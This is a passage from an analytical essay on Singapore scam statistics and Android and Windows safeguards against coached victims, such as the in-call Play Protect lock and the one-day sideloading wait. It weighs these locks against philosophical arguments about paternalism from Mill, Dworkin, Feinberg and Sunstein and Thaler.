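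The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that losses from malware-enabled scams fell significantly that year. Cases of scammers posing as government officials more than doubled over the same period. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* extends the figures to June 2026.

| Singapore | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
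|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 51,501 | 37,308 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| All scam losses (S$ million) | 1,112.4 | 913.1 | 500.2 | 410.6 |
| Losses to fake government officials (S$ million) | 151.3 | 242.9 | 132.9 | 90.8 |
| Losses to business e-mail scams (S$ million) | 88.5 | 35.3 | 19.5 | 57.3 |

These figures don't support the view that all the losses moved to other kinds of scam. Losses to fake officials rose by S$91.6 million in 2025, while losses to all other scams combined fell by about S$291 million. Even if that entire rise had shifted from other scams, it would account for less than a third of their fall. Losses to fake officials then dropped in the first half of 2026. Losses to business e-mail scams almost tripled, but they had fallen by 60% the year before. These losses come from companies paying fraudulent invoices, so they are unlikely to be the work of scammers who gave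 up on Android malware.

The number of scams in which victims transferred the money themselves fell by about 12%, from about 15,500 in the first half of 2025 to 13,600 in the first half of 2026. Their share of all scams rose from 78.8% to 80.8% because other cases fell faster, by about 22%. The higher share is therefore weak evidence of displacement, in which scammers who can't take over a phone persuade its owner to pay them instead.

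Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49.1% in the first half of 2026. Cases that began on messaging platforms also fell, by 2.0%, so scammers did not visibly move from calls to messages.

None of this shows that the block on turning off Play Protect reduced losses. *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) reports that the number of malware-enabled scams had already fallen notably in 2024, when the block had barely begun. Singapore also introduced many other measures, including limits on SIM cards, restrictions on people who lend their bank accounts to scammers, and caning for scam offences. The wave of malware scams that cost victims S$2.4 million made up less than 0.3% of the S$913.1 million lost to all scams in 2025, so preventing every such loss would not have noticeably changed the national total.

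Malware scanners can prevent only some scams because victims make a large share of the payments themselves. In about four out of five Singapore scams, the scammer didn't need control of the victim's account, so it usually made no difference whether Play Protect was on. Protecting the off switch can help in the remaining cases, and in scams that use a malicious app to prepare for a later payment.

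A determined attacker with one valuable target will probably get around a safeguard, as the intruders who worked from unmonitored machines did. Most phone scammers have many possible targets and make money only if enough of them comply, so an extra obstacle can reduce losses even when some scammers get around it. For example, a scammer can tell iPhone owners to borrow an Android phone, but some won't be able to, and a friend asked to lend one may want to know why.

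## Can an off switch serve the owner but not a scammer?

If one tap turns off a phone's scanner, a scammer only has to talk the owner into that tap. A permanent lock would prevent this, but it would also stop an owner who has a good reason to turn the scanner off. Designs between these extremes require something that the owner can easily provide and an attacker can't. A fingerprint check, for example, stops a thief who has stolen the phone, but not a scammer who coaches the owner, because the owner will willingly provide the fingerprint. Phone scammers work mostly by staying on the line and hurrying the victim, so a design that stops coaching has to interfere with those tactics.

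### Locks that last as long as a call

Android disables the off switch for Play Protect, its app scanner, during phone calls and during voice and video calls in popular apps, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play Protect cannot be disabled during phone and video calls*. A message on the settings screen warns that a request to turn off app scanning may be part of a scam. Google first tried the lock in Singapore and now applies it worldwide. Android also blocks first-time installations from outside the store and new accessibility permissions during calls. When a call ends, Android prompts anyone still sharing their screen to stop, according to Google's *Android Security*.

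The lock is a minor inconvenience for most owners, who can hang up, change the setting and call back. It is more of a problem for people who need help by phone. Accessibility permissions are meant to let apps read the screen aloud or press buttons for disabled people, and a blind person setting up such an app may want a helpline adviser to stay on the line throughout.

Android applies the lock only to calls with people outside the user's contacts, so it doesn't interfere when a user's daughter is helping with the phone. But a scammer can get around it by asking the victim to save the number as "Bank security" and then calling again, or by sending the instructions by text. Many of the Singapore scams already began on WhatsApp. Both methods give the victim more chances to become suspicious, but neither is difficult.

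Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number they haven't saved. The user can end the call and stop sharing with one tap, but has to wait 30 seconds to continue. Google tested the warning in the United Kingdom, extended it to most major banks there, and began pilots in Brazil, India and the United States.

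A 30-second pause barely delays either a legitimate customer or a scammer. In the earlier example, a technical-support scammer made about $257 per hour of talking. Adding 30 seconds to every 17-minute call would reduce that to about $249. The pause can therefore reduce losses only if victims use it to change their minds.

### Android's one-day wait

Google's most elaborate attempt at a switch that scammers can't use is the "advanced flow" for sideloading, which means installing apps from outside an official store. Google began releasing it in August 2026 as part of developer verification, a larger programme that requires app developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Apps from unregistered developers can't be installed the normal way, but the advanced flow lets owners install them anyway.

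Google built the flow around scammers who keep victims on the phone and frighten them with threats of financial ruin, arrest or harm to a relative. Each step makes a particular tactic harder:

| Step | Tactic it answers | What a scammer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode, a hidden settings menu | Getting the victim to approve something with one tap | Give longer instructions |
| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | Presenting the security screens as a formality | Tell the victim what to answer |
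| Restart the phone and unlock it | Staying on the line or watching the screen | Call again |
| Wait 24 hours | Creating urgency | Come back the next day |
| Confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Finishing the process without the owner | Have the victim do it |
| Allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely | Relying on a permission that the owner forgot to remove | Exploit an indefinite permission later |

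The owner then still gets a warning with each app from an unverified developer, but can tap "Install anyway".

The coaching question can warn a coached victim even if the victim lies in response. Simons (2026), in *Take a look*, describes a screenshot of the question from one user's phone, which asks whether someone told the user to allow sideloading. For a victim who has just heard from "the bank" that this is routine, the question describes the scam in progress. An honest user can answer it with one tap, so it doesn't have to work often to be worthwhile.

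The 24-hour wait probably provides most of the protection. A victim who believes that money is leaving their account right now has time to check the balance, call the real bank or mention it to someone at home. The wait is less useful against slow scams. A caller who has spent three weeks posing as an investment adviser can start the process on Monday and finish it on Tuesday without raising suspicion.

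Android Authority expected people who install many unregistered apps to go through the process and its wait once, on the day they set up a new phone, and then allow the apps indefinitely. If the steps take five minutes of attention, they cost about $1.20 at the $14.50 an hour that Herley used to value users' time. The delay matters much more to someone who needs an unregistered app today. They can avoid the wait by installing the app from a computer with ADB, a developer's tool, but only if they have a computer and know how to use the tool.

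An indefinite permission also means the owner gets no waiting period during any later scam. Someone who enabled the flow in January to install a game emulator won't have a day to reflect if a fake police officer calls in June. The "Install anyway" warning will still appear, but by then the owner may have tapped through it dozens of times.

### Where the rule applies so far

Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers Google-certified phones running Android 7 or later, and only apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The seven stores include Google Play and those run by Samsung and Xiaomi.

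This leaves out the route that scammers use most. According to Google research cited by 9to5Google, more than 95% of installations of the main families of malicious apps that abuse permissions linked to financial fraud came from web browsers, messaging apps, file managers and similar sources. The Singapore victims who installed an app through a WhatsApp link used this route, so a fall in malware losses there this autumn would not be evidence that the one-day wait works.

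The global rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will reach every installation source over several months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Developers have registered millions of apps, which Google says account for over 99% of Android installs. Google's figure doesn't show whether the remaining installs, under 1%, belong to a few people who use mostly unregistered apps or to a much larger group who each depend on one.

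### Objecting to the delay, and objecting to registration

Critics of the programme are really making two separate complaints, and a good answer to one may not help with the other.

Critics of the delay argue that adults who understand a risk shouldn't have to wait a day to use a phone they own. OSnews' *Google to introduce overly onerous hoops to prevent "sideloading"* accepts some frightening warnings and perhaps one restart but calls adding developer mode and a 24-hour wait "insanity". Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 readers in which 79% thought either that the rules made Android less open or that they were overkill. These enthusiasts are more likely than most people to bear the inconvenience and probably less likely to need the protection, so the poll is a better measure of annoyance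 than of whether the rule is worthwhile.

Critics first objected to registration, which requires developers to identify themselves to Google even if they never use its store, and the best-known critics concentrate on this complaint. Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026) is an open letter to Google dated 24 February, weeks before Google published the details of the wait. Its 54 listed signatories include F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They object that developers must accept Google's terms, pay a fee and upload government identification. They also fear that Google could disable any app across Android, by mistake or for political or commercial reasons.

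EFF is most concerned about governments. It points out that Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting the movements of US immigration agents, at least partly because of government threats, and that Google quickly did the same in its own store. A developer of a privacy tool for dissidents would now have to trust Google not to give their name to the authorities. EFF also sees a commercial motive, because the register shows Google which apps its competitors are developing and how they distribute them. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) adds that requiring legal names could endanger developers.

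Google's main reply is the advanced flow. Matthew Forsythe, who directs product management for Android app safety, told developers that it lets experienced users install unregistered apps "when they choose to accept the risk" while protecting everyone else from manipulation. For small developers, Google introduced free accounts that require no government identification. Students and hobbyists can use these accounts to share apps with up to 50 devices, raised from an original limit of 20.

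The flow answers the complaint about delay fairly well, because the wait happens once and ADB avoids it, but it answers the complaint about registration much less well. An anonymous developer can still publish an app, but everyone who wants it must first wait a day and accept warnings about unverified developers. Many won't bother, and an app for protesters may be useless if most of them can't install it in time. The free accounts don't help such a developer reach thousands of strangers either.

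Google could also restrict or remove the flow without the owner's consent. Keep Android Open objects that the company delivers it through Play Services, background software that Google can update without changing the operating system. In a statement quoted in *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation*, the F-Droid team complained that the flow existed only as a blog post and mock-ups. Its release in August resolved that complaint, but the flow is still a weak guarantee because Google can withdraw it.

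The open letter is less convincing when it argues that Android's existing protections are enough. One of its examples is Play Protect, "which users can choose to enable or disable". The Singapore cases show that scammers exploit this choice. They don't show how often, so the letter's demand for better evidence is reasonable, but its claim that nobody has presented any evidence of a weakness is wrong.

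Google could have imposed the delay without registration, for example by requiring a one-day wait before any first installation from outside a store. That would protect developers' anonymity but delay many more users, including those installing well-known apps from a company's website. Registration lets Google reserve the wait for less than 1% of installs. It also hinders scammers, who need a new identity each time Google bans one. Some will probably pay other people to register for them.

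The delay could instead depend on what an app can do. Few games need to read text messages or control the screen, and the malicious apps in the Singapore scams did both. A wait that applied only to unknown apps requesting such permissions would affect fewer legitimate users and wouldn't require anyone's passport. Google already blocks some risky apps on this basis in its "enhanced fraud protection" pilots. But scammers could make an app that requests the permissions only after it is installed, so the wait would have to apply to granting permissions as well as to installation.

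### Fingerprints, and thieves who know the PIN

A thief who watches someone enter a PIN and then takes the phone can do almost anything the owner can, including turning off the features meant to recover it. Waiting periods are a poor defence against this, because the thief may keep the phone for days. Requiring something the thief couldn't have seen is more effective.

Android's Identity Check requires a fingerprint or face scan for high-risk actions (Bayton, 2026). Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a similar check in Android 17. Once the owner marks a phone as lost, unlocking it takes a fingerprint or face scan as well as the PIN, so a thief who knows the PIN can't get back in or turn off tracking.

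Fingerprint checks burden people whose prints don't scan well or whose injuries make scanning difficult. They also prevent help that the owner wants. A man in hospital may give his sister his PIN so that she can deal with his phone, but he can't give her his fingerprint.

The advanced flow accepts a PIN instead of a fingerprint at the final step, so it works on phones without a working sensor, but a thief who knows the PIN can complete it after a day. The weaker check is probably sensible, because the flow exists to stop scammers from coaching owners, and a stricter check wouldn't stop a coached owner.

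### Locks that people choose in advance

People who know they are likely targets can turn on Android's Advanced Protection, which makes it harder for anyone, including themselves under pressure, to weaken their phone's security. In Android 17, it also removes accessibility permissions from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Malicious apps often abuse these permissions, but some harmless apps use them to automate tasks and may stop working.

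Google has a related account programme aimed at people such as journalists and campaign workers. According to Engadget, members can't turn off Play Protect until they leave the programme through their Google account, and they may then have to restart the phone and wait a while. A scammer would therefore have to coach them through an extra, less familiar process first.

The owner agreed to these restrictions when nobody was applying pressure, so they are easier to justify than restrictions a company imposes on everyone. Their main weakness is that they protect only people who turn them on. A retired teacher who has never heard of Advanced Protection may be more likely to fall victim to phone fraud than the journalist who uses it.

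The new three-hour pause for Advanced Protection is sensible for someone who needs to install one blocked app. Previously, they had to turn everything off and might forget to turn it back on. But three hours is plenty for a scammer, who may need only one call. Combining the pause with the in-call lock would make it harder to abuse.

### Asking a second person

Instagram requires teenagers under 16 to get a parent's permission to turn off nudity blurring. This also guards against an adult who has won a teenager's trust and asks them to change the setting, because the adult would have to deceive the parent too, or persuade the teenager to deceive them.

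The second person needs to be attentive and well-meaning. A parent who approves every request adds only a short delay. A teenager with a hostile or controlling parent may have good reasons not to ask, especially if the request would reveal something private.

The same design could protect adults who choose it. Someone worried about their memory could name a friend who has to agree before Play Protect is turned off. A scammer would then also have to convince the friend, who hasn't spent half an hour listening to a fake bank employee. But relatives also commit financial abuse, and this design could give an abusive relative some control over the owner's phone. The owner should therefore be able to replace the person they named, but only after a wait. Otherwise, a scammer could get the owner to replace that person first and then turn off Play Protect.

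### Protecting the switch from other software

Attackers may try to switch off protection themselves rather than trick the owner into doing it. On Windows, a malicious program with administrator rights can try to turn off Microsoft Defender, the built-in antivirus, by changing its settings. Tamper protection, which is on by default on home computers, blocks other programs from making such changes. The owner can still turn off Defender's live scanning by hand in the Windows Security app.

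Ordinary users lose almost nothing, because they rarely change antivirus settings with a script. Administrators who do must use Microsoft's management tools instead, because their scripted commands will fail. In an organisation that manages tamper protection centrally, an intruder who takes over an employee's computer can't turn it off on that machine. This would have been useful in many of the ransomware cases Cisco Talos investigated, where attackers removed security products that didn't require a password.

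Tamper protection is meant to stop software from changing the antivirus settings, but it lets the person at the keyboard change them, so it doesn't protect an owner who is being coached by a scammer. A fake technician can have the owner open Windows Security and click the switch, a route Microsoft deliberately left open. An attacker with enough control over the operating system may also be able to stop the antivirus without changing its settings.

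### Narrow switches and switches that expire

The simplest switch turns a protection off completely and for good, but many owners who use it only want to do something like install one app. Suppose that 1,000 owners each turn off a scanner for this reason, at times spread evenly over a year, and forget to turn it back on. By the end of the year, their phones will have been unprotected for about 500 years in total. If the scanner turned itself back on after a day, the total would be less than three years. Chrome on Android reminds users to turn Play Protect back on, which should help, but it still relies on them to act.

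An off switch that expires does little against a scammer who coaches the owner into using it, since the scammer does the damage within minutes. It helps against later threats, when the owner has forgotten that protection is off. Stopping a scammer who is already on the phone requires a call lock or a waiting period.

Expiry can also backfire. If an owner disables the advanced flow, updates to apps from unregistered developers fail until the owner turns it back on, which requires another 24-hour wait if more than ten minutes have passed. Someone who chose seven days will probably face the same problem when an app needs an update in the second week. They can leave the app without its security fixes, wait again, or choose "indefinitely". Many will choose "indefinitely", the less safe option, to avoid repeating the wait.

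Google has a reason for blocking updates too. Android Authority reports that Mishaal Rahman, who manages Google's relations with the Android community, answered critics by warning that an update could make an installed app malicious. But instead of allowing all unregistered developers or none, Android could let the owner approve one developer and then accept updates that carry the same digital signature. The owner would still be at risk if that developer turned malicious, but would have to repeat the full process to install an app from another unregistered developer.

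An off switch can also be less useful to a scammer if other protections stay on. Android now hides one-time passwords in text messages from most apps for three hours. If a victim turns off Play Protect, Android's app scanner, and installs a malicious app, this delay should make it harder for the scammer to steal a code that the bank sends a minute later. The delay is a minor inconvenience for the owner, and a scammer can't get around it by asking the owner to turn off Play Protect.

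### Do delays reduce losses?

No published figures show whether any of these locks or delays reduces the money people lose. Google mostly reports how often its protections intervened. Its enhanced fraud protection pilots had blocked 36 million risky installation attempts on 10 million devices by the end of 2024, and Play Protect blocked 266 million in 2025. These totals include repeated attempts on the same phone (an average of 3.6 per device in the pilots) and may include harmless apps that the owner wanted. Google also reports that the 30-second warning helped "thousands" of British users end potentially expensive calls, but it doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on, or how many of the calls were scams.

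Google justifies the one-day wait by citing a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scams cost consumers $442 billion in a year. The wait can prevent only the losses that depend on a malicious app, and most scam victims in Singapore make the payment themselves.

Counting the people who start the advanced flow and never finish it wouldn't show whether the wait protects users from scams either. Some will be victims who recognized the scam overnight, but others will be legitimate users who gave up, so the count could be high even if the wait protected nobody.

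A randomised trial could separate the two. The obvious design would impose the wait on only some phones, but it would need many phones because malware fraud is rare. If one owner in 10,000 loses money to a malicious app each year and the wait halves that, each group would need about 470,000 phones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google could run a trial this large during the 2027 rollout by randomly choosing which phones get the rule first.

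A much smaller trial could randomly assign people who have already started the flow to wait either an hour or the full day. If 2% of the one-hour group and 1% of the 24-hour group went on to lose money to a scam within a month, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This design would miss any scammers who stop trying because the flow exists, but it would show whether waiting 24 hours protects people better than waiting one.

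Either trial would need to count losses to every kind of scam, so that a victim who couldn't install the app and bought gold bars instead isn't counted as a success. Banks and police have that information and Google mostly doesn't, so either trial would need their cooperation and would have to protect the privacy of the people involved. Researchers should also ask legitimate users whether they got the app they wanted, how long it took and whether they left the permission on afterwards.

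## When may someone else take the switch away?

Android overrules the owner when it locks Play Protect on during a phone call. Whether a company or a government may do that depends partly on whether it is protecting owners from other people, owners from their own choices, or other people from the owner. Few people object to restraining someone who is hurting others, but moral philosophers have long argued about restraining adults for their own good, which they call paternalism.

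### Mill's argument against protecting adults from themselves

The classic argument against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, published in 1859. Mill's harm principle holds that the only purpose for which anyone may use power over an adult against their will is "to prevent harm to others". Other people may advise, plead with or argue with an adult who is about to make a mistake, but they may not use force. Mill defends the principle in steps:

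1. Adults care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and they know their own feelings and circumstances far better.
2. Outsiders who overrule them have to rely on general assumptions about people, which may be false or may not fit the individual.
3. Interference in purely personal matters will therefore often be mistaken.
4. Even when adults ignore good advice and make mistakes, those mistakes do less harm than letting others force them to do what is supposedly good for them.

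The second step describes a scam detector fairly well, because its model has learned what scams usually look like but has almost no information about the owner's life. In the earlier example with one scam per 1,000 messages, a detector that blocked messages instead of warning about them would stop about five harmless messages for every scam.

In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin pointed out that this reasoning can't support an absolute ban on interference. If people are usually the best judges of their own interests, the presumption should be against interfering, except where people usually judge badly. Dworkin found another argument in Mill that doesn't depend on people choosing well. Making one's own choices is part of being an independent person, so coercing adults for their own good wrongs them even when it benefits them.

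In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a person about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, with no time for a warning. An onlooker may pull the person back without really infringing their liberty, because the person "does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, the onlooker should warn the person and let them decide, since nobody else can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

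Phones rarely meet the conditions of the bridge example. A detector estimates a probability, and there is almost always time to display a warning. So Mill's text supports warnings in most cases, and anyone defending a lock on Mill's grounds has to argue that the owner can't think properly at that moment.

### What counts as paternalism?

Dworkin originally defined paternalism, roughly, as interfering with a person's freedom of action for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Dworkin later defined it, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and only because of a belief that doing so will benefit them.

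By this definition, the in-call lock is paternalistic if Google's only reason for it is to protect owners. A scam detector that is merely on by default probably isn't, because the owner loses no option.

Google's registration of app developers is closer to what Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism, which restricts one group to protect another that could have avoided the harm itself. Dworkin suggests this may need stronger reasons, since the people who lose freedom don't benefit. That supports the anonymous developers who object to registering. But scam victims install malicious apps because someone has lied to them, so registration is also a measure against fraud, which Mill thought society could rightly suppress.

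The philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to explain the bridge example without giving up Mill's respect for voluntary choices. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is voluntary. This view is called soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also permits overriding some fully voluntary choices.

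Suppose the person at the bridge speaks only Japanese and the onlooker doesn't speak it. A soft paternalist may hold the person back until someone can explain the danger. If the person then understands and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let them, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop them.

For Feinberg, it makes no difference how large the harm is or how little force it would take to prevent it. As Heidi Malm (2005) explains, he regarded competent adults as sovereign over their own lives, even in trivial matters. A soft paternalist therefore can't defend a 30-second pause just because it is short. The pause has to help establish whether the choice is voluntary, and it should end once that is clear. Google therefore has good reason to let owners avoid the one-day wait by installing an app from a computer with ADB, since being able to use a developer's tool is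 some evidence that they know what they are doing.

### Defaults that leave the choice open

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) look for a way to help people without removing any of their options. They reject the assumption that almost everyone almost always makes the best choice for themselves. People generally choose worse where they have little experience. A chess novice playing an expert, for example, will make moves that a hint could improve.

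Sunstein and Thaler then argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dishes first, and customers tend to take more of what comes first. The director could arrange the food to benefit the customers, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would have chosen anyway. The last option is difficult because customers' choices depend partly on the order. Putting the fruit first doesn't force anyone to eat it, so Sunstein and Thaler conclude that planners should choose the arrangement most likely to benefit people and let them opt out freely.

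A phone company faces the same problem, since a scam detector has to be on or off when the phone leaves the factory. The company could instead make every owner choose during set-up. Sunstein and Thaler argue that people sometimes don't want to choose, so forcing them to is itself a kind of paternalism. The British broadband filters also suggest that customers in a hurry may answer a compulsory question with very little thought.

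Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed a similar approach, asymmetric paternalism, in *Regulation for Conservatives*. A policy should help people who make mistakes while costing very little to people who don't. In the simplest form, a policy is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the share of people who would make a mistake, *B* is their average benefit and *C* is the average cost to everyone else.

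Suppose scammers are coaching 1% of the people who start Android's advanced flow, and the one-day wait saves half of these victims from losing $2,300. The average benefit per victim is $1,150, so the wait is worthwhile if it costs each other user less than about $11.60. If scammers are coaching only 0.1%, the limit falls to about $1.15, and many people would pay more than that to get an app today. The case for the wait therefore depends heavily on the share of users being coached, which Google hasn't published.

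Unlike Feinberg's, this test adds up gains and losses across different people, so a large enough benefit to victims can justify a burden on people who are choosing freely. The difference matters a great deal for a lock, but little for a default that anyone can change in seconds.

### Objections to steering people

Defaults often work because people don't think about them, and some critics dislike them for that reason. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are, on the face of it, "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). In a comparison that Jason Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they say that a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt has still made a choice, though from limited options, whereas someone who brushes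 their teeth because of a subliminal message has not.

Companies can partly answer this objection by being open about their use of defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. The objection is also weaker for warnings than for silent blocking. A scam detector that is on by default bypasses the owner's deliberation once, when the phone is new. After that, each warning gives the owner something to think about, unlike a filter that hides content without telling them.

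The people who design defaults also have interests of their own. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, points to substantial evidence that sellers can manipulate what people believe. A phone company might present a setting as protective when it also collects data or puts rival app stores at a disadvantage. Sunstein and Thaler reply that bad plans do less damage when people can reject them. But that safeguard is weakest for the most influential defaults, because people who never notice a default won't reject it when it is harmful.

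Dworkin's rule for paternalistic laws is a better safeguard. Anyone who wants to restrict people must first produce strong evidence of the harm and of how likely it is, and citizens don't have to prove their conduct is safe. A phone company could meet a similar standard by publishing how much money its locks save.

A designer also can't know what each user wants. Farrell (2011) complains in *Nudge and Democracy* that nudging gives the planner too little feedback. Korobkin (2009) argues in *Libertarian Welfarism* that requiring airbags in every car must harm many buyers, even if it helps many others, because the government can't write a separate rule for each person.

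An opt-out helps here because people can turn off a default that doesn't suit them. The problem also matters more when people's aims differ widely. Hardly anyone wants to give their savings to a scammer, so a company can safely assume that its users don't. Adults disagree much more about whether they want software to blur nude images.

Sunstein, writing in The New York Review of Books, argues against Mill that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the person choosing. That is plausible for scams, because Google sees millions of them and most owners see a few. But the owner still knows better how much a missed call or a day's delay would hurt them. A warning with an off switch uses what both of them know, whereas a lock uses only what Google knows.

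### Five people and the off switch

| Case | What most of the theories allow | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| A caller whom a scammer is coaching | A warning and a short interruption | Whether to remove the off switch during the call |
| A lucid adult who has read the warnings and still sends money | Repeated warnings | Whether anyone may stop the payment |
| A fifteen-year-old | A lock that a parent controls | How much say the teenager should have |
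| The owner of an infected computer that attacks others | Cutting off the attack | Very little |
| A security researcher who needs malicious software | A way past the scanner | Whether the researcher has to identify themselves |

The woman in the earlier example, whose caller tells her to turn off Play Protect, is in a similar position to the person on the bridge. She wants to protect her money and is about to do something that will lose it. If the caller has frightened her enough, she also fits Mill's exception for people who can't think properly. Feinberg would say her false belief makes the choice less voluntary, and Dworkin singles out decisions that people make under extreme pressure and can't reverse.

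Sunstein and Thaler's approach protects her least because it lets people opt out freely, and the scammer is using that opt-out. Their argument assumes that people who reject a default are following their own wishes, but that assumption fails in her case. An in-call lock is easy to justify here because it ends when the caller's pressure is likely to ease.

The lucid adult is the hardest of the five. Suppose a man has read his bank's warnings and believes that a woman he has never met is probably a fraud, but still wants to take the chance and send her $5,000. If he can afford the loss, Mill and Feinberg would let him, as they would let him bet on a horse.

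But he may be certain that she is real, because the scammer has answered each of his doubts convincingly. He has read the warnings and is still deceived. Mill thought that adults should be free to ignore advice and make mistakes, which supports letting him pay. Mill also wrote that conduct affecting other people is a private matter only with their "undeceived consent". That is a reason to stop the scammer, but it doesn't clearly justify stopping the man.

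Soft paternalists have more room to intervene. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg, lists misinformation among the things that make conduct non-voluntary. On that view, the bank could hold the payment while it shows him, for instance, that the woman's photographs belong to someone else. But if every false belief made a choice involuntary, a bank could block any investment it considered foolish. A reasonable limit is to intervene only when the belief comes from another person's lie and the customer hasn't had a fair chance to check it.

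Once he has had that chance and still insists, only a hard paternalist would keep blocking him. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein names Sarah Conly among the defenders of coercive paternalism and accepts that even supporters of nudges might favour bans when the evidence is very strong. Singapore's police can already temporarily restrict the bank account of someone who still insists.

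Mill's principle doesn't apply to the fifteen-year-old, because Mill limited it to adults. Dworkin describes parental control as a bet that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. Researchers could check that bet by asking 20-year-olds whether they are glad their parents controlled the nudity blur on Instagram. The bet looks worse if the parent is hostile, and it gets worse as the teenager approaches adulthood, so a lock that lapses at 16 is easier to defend than one that lasts until 18.

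Disconnecting an infected computer that is attacking other people isn't paternalism, because the purpose is to protect those people. Mill held that personal liberty doesn't cover conduct that causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. But the owner may not know about the infection, and Mill urged more caution about punishing people for failing to act than for acting. The internet provider could first block the harmful traffic and tell the owner, then disconnect the computer only if that fails.

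An uninfected computer with its antivirus turned off might harm others one day, but Mill thought society should tolerate such indirect risks for the sake of freedom. His treatment of drunkenness suggests a compromise. He would leave ordinary drinkers alone but place a special restriction on someone already convicted of violence while drunk. Similarly, a provider could require antivirus software only for owners who had repeatedly failed to clean a computer that was attacking others.

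The security researcher resembles someone who buys poison for a legitimate purpose, another of Mill's examples. Mill accepted warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that a substance was poisonous. He thought requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase went too far, because it would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register of who bought the poison, how much they bought and why, sometimes with a witness present.

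A scanner could likewise record who exempted a folder from scanning and why, without requiring anyone's approval. A company or government that kept a central register of these records would know who handles malicious software, which raises the same worry about exposure as developer registration. Keeping the record on the researcher's own machine would avoid this but would be less useful against criminals. The researcher also has to keep malware samples away from other people's computers, and Mill's principle would allow rules about that.

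### Can a bad choice prove that it wasn't voluntary?

Soft paternalism depends on being able to tell which choices are voluntary. According to the lecture notes on Feinberg, some risks are so unreasonable that we can presume from the choice itself that it wasn't voluntary. The notes add that the aim is to judge whether the person chose freely, not whether they chose wisely. But if foolishness is enough to show that a choice wasn't free, soft paternalists can override every choice they consider foolish, which makes their view hard paternalism.

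Dworkin's discussion of seat belts shows how easily this happens. A driver who knows the risks says fastening the belt is too much trouble. Dworkin considers this irrational, partly because after a serious accident the driver would admit that the trouble wasn't so bad. But people often regret reasonable risks that turn out badly too, and drivers who never crash have nothing to regret. A fairer test is what the driver would choose before knowing the outcome, with the facts at hand and no pressure to answer.

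Evidence about the circumstances is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the choice. In the earlier example, scammers had coached only 100 of the 20,100 owners who turned off Play Protect. Suppose that 60% of the coached owners, but only 0.1% of the others, were sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number when they turned it off. Of the 80 owners in that situation, 60 would have been coached, or 75%. A lock that applied only in these circumstances would inconvenience 20 of the 20,000 owners who chose freely.

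Several other kinds of evidence could support the inference:

- The owner's reason can be checked. If she says her bank asked her to turn off the scanner, a call to the bank's published number will settle whether it did.
- The choice may conflict with one she made calmly. Someone who turned on Advanced Protection last month and wants it off in the middle of a call has probably not changed her mind about security.
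- She may not want the same thing tomorrow.

None of these kinds of evidence is conclusive. A woman may turn off Advanced Protection during a call because her new employer's support desk needs her to install something. A choice can also be stable for bad reasons, as when a man has believed for three weeks that his online girlfriend is real. But each kind of evidence can point either way, so it can also show that a foolish-looking choice was free, which the foolishness of the choice can't do.

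Dworkin's examples of smokers show that the right remedy depends on why someone smokes. Some people don't know the risk and need information. Others want to stop but lack the willpower, and restraining them helps them do what they already want. The difficult cases are people who know the facts but give them too little weight, perhaps because the danger seems remote. Many owners who turn off a scanner are probably like this, since almost everyone has heard of scams but few expect to fall for one. Treating their optimism as a lack of freedom would justify locking almost everyone's phone, because most people are optimistic about something.

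### Binding oneself in advance

People can also ask for a restriction before they need it. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. When he begged to be freed, they were right to refuse, because this was the change of mind he had wanted to guard against.

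A phone owner could similarly choose in January that nobody, including herself, can turn off Play Protect without waiting a day. If a fake police officer calls in June and persuades her to turn it off, the delay she chose still applies. It interferes with what she wants in June, but she consented to it, so it isn't paternalism under Dworkin's later definition.

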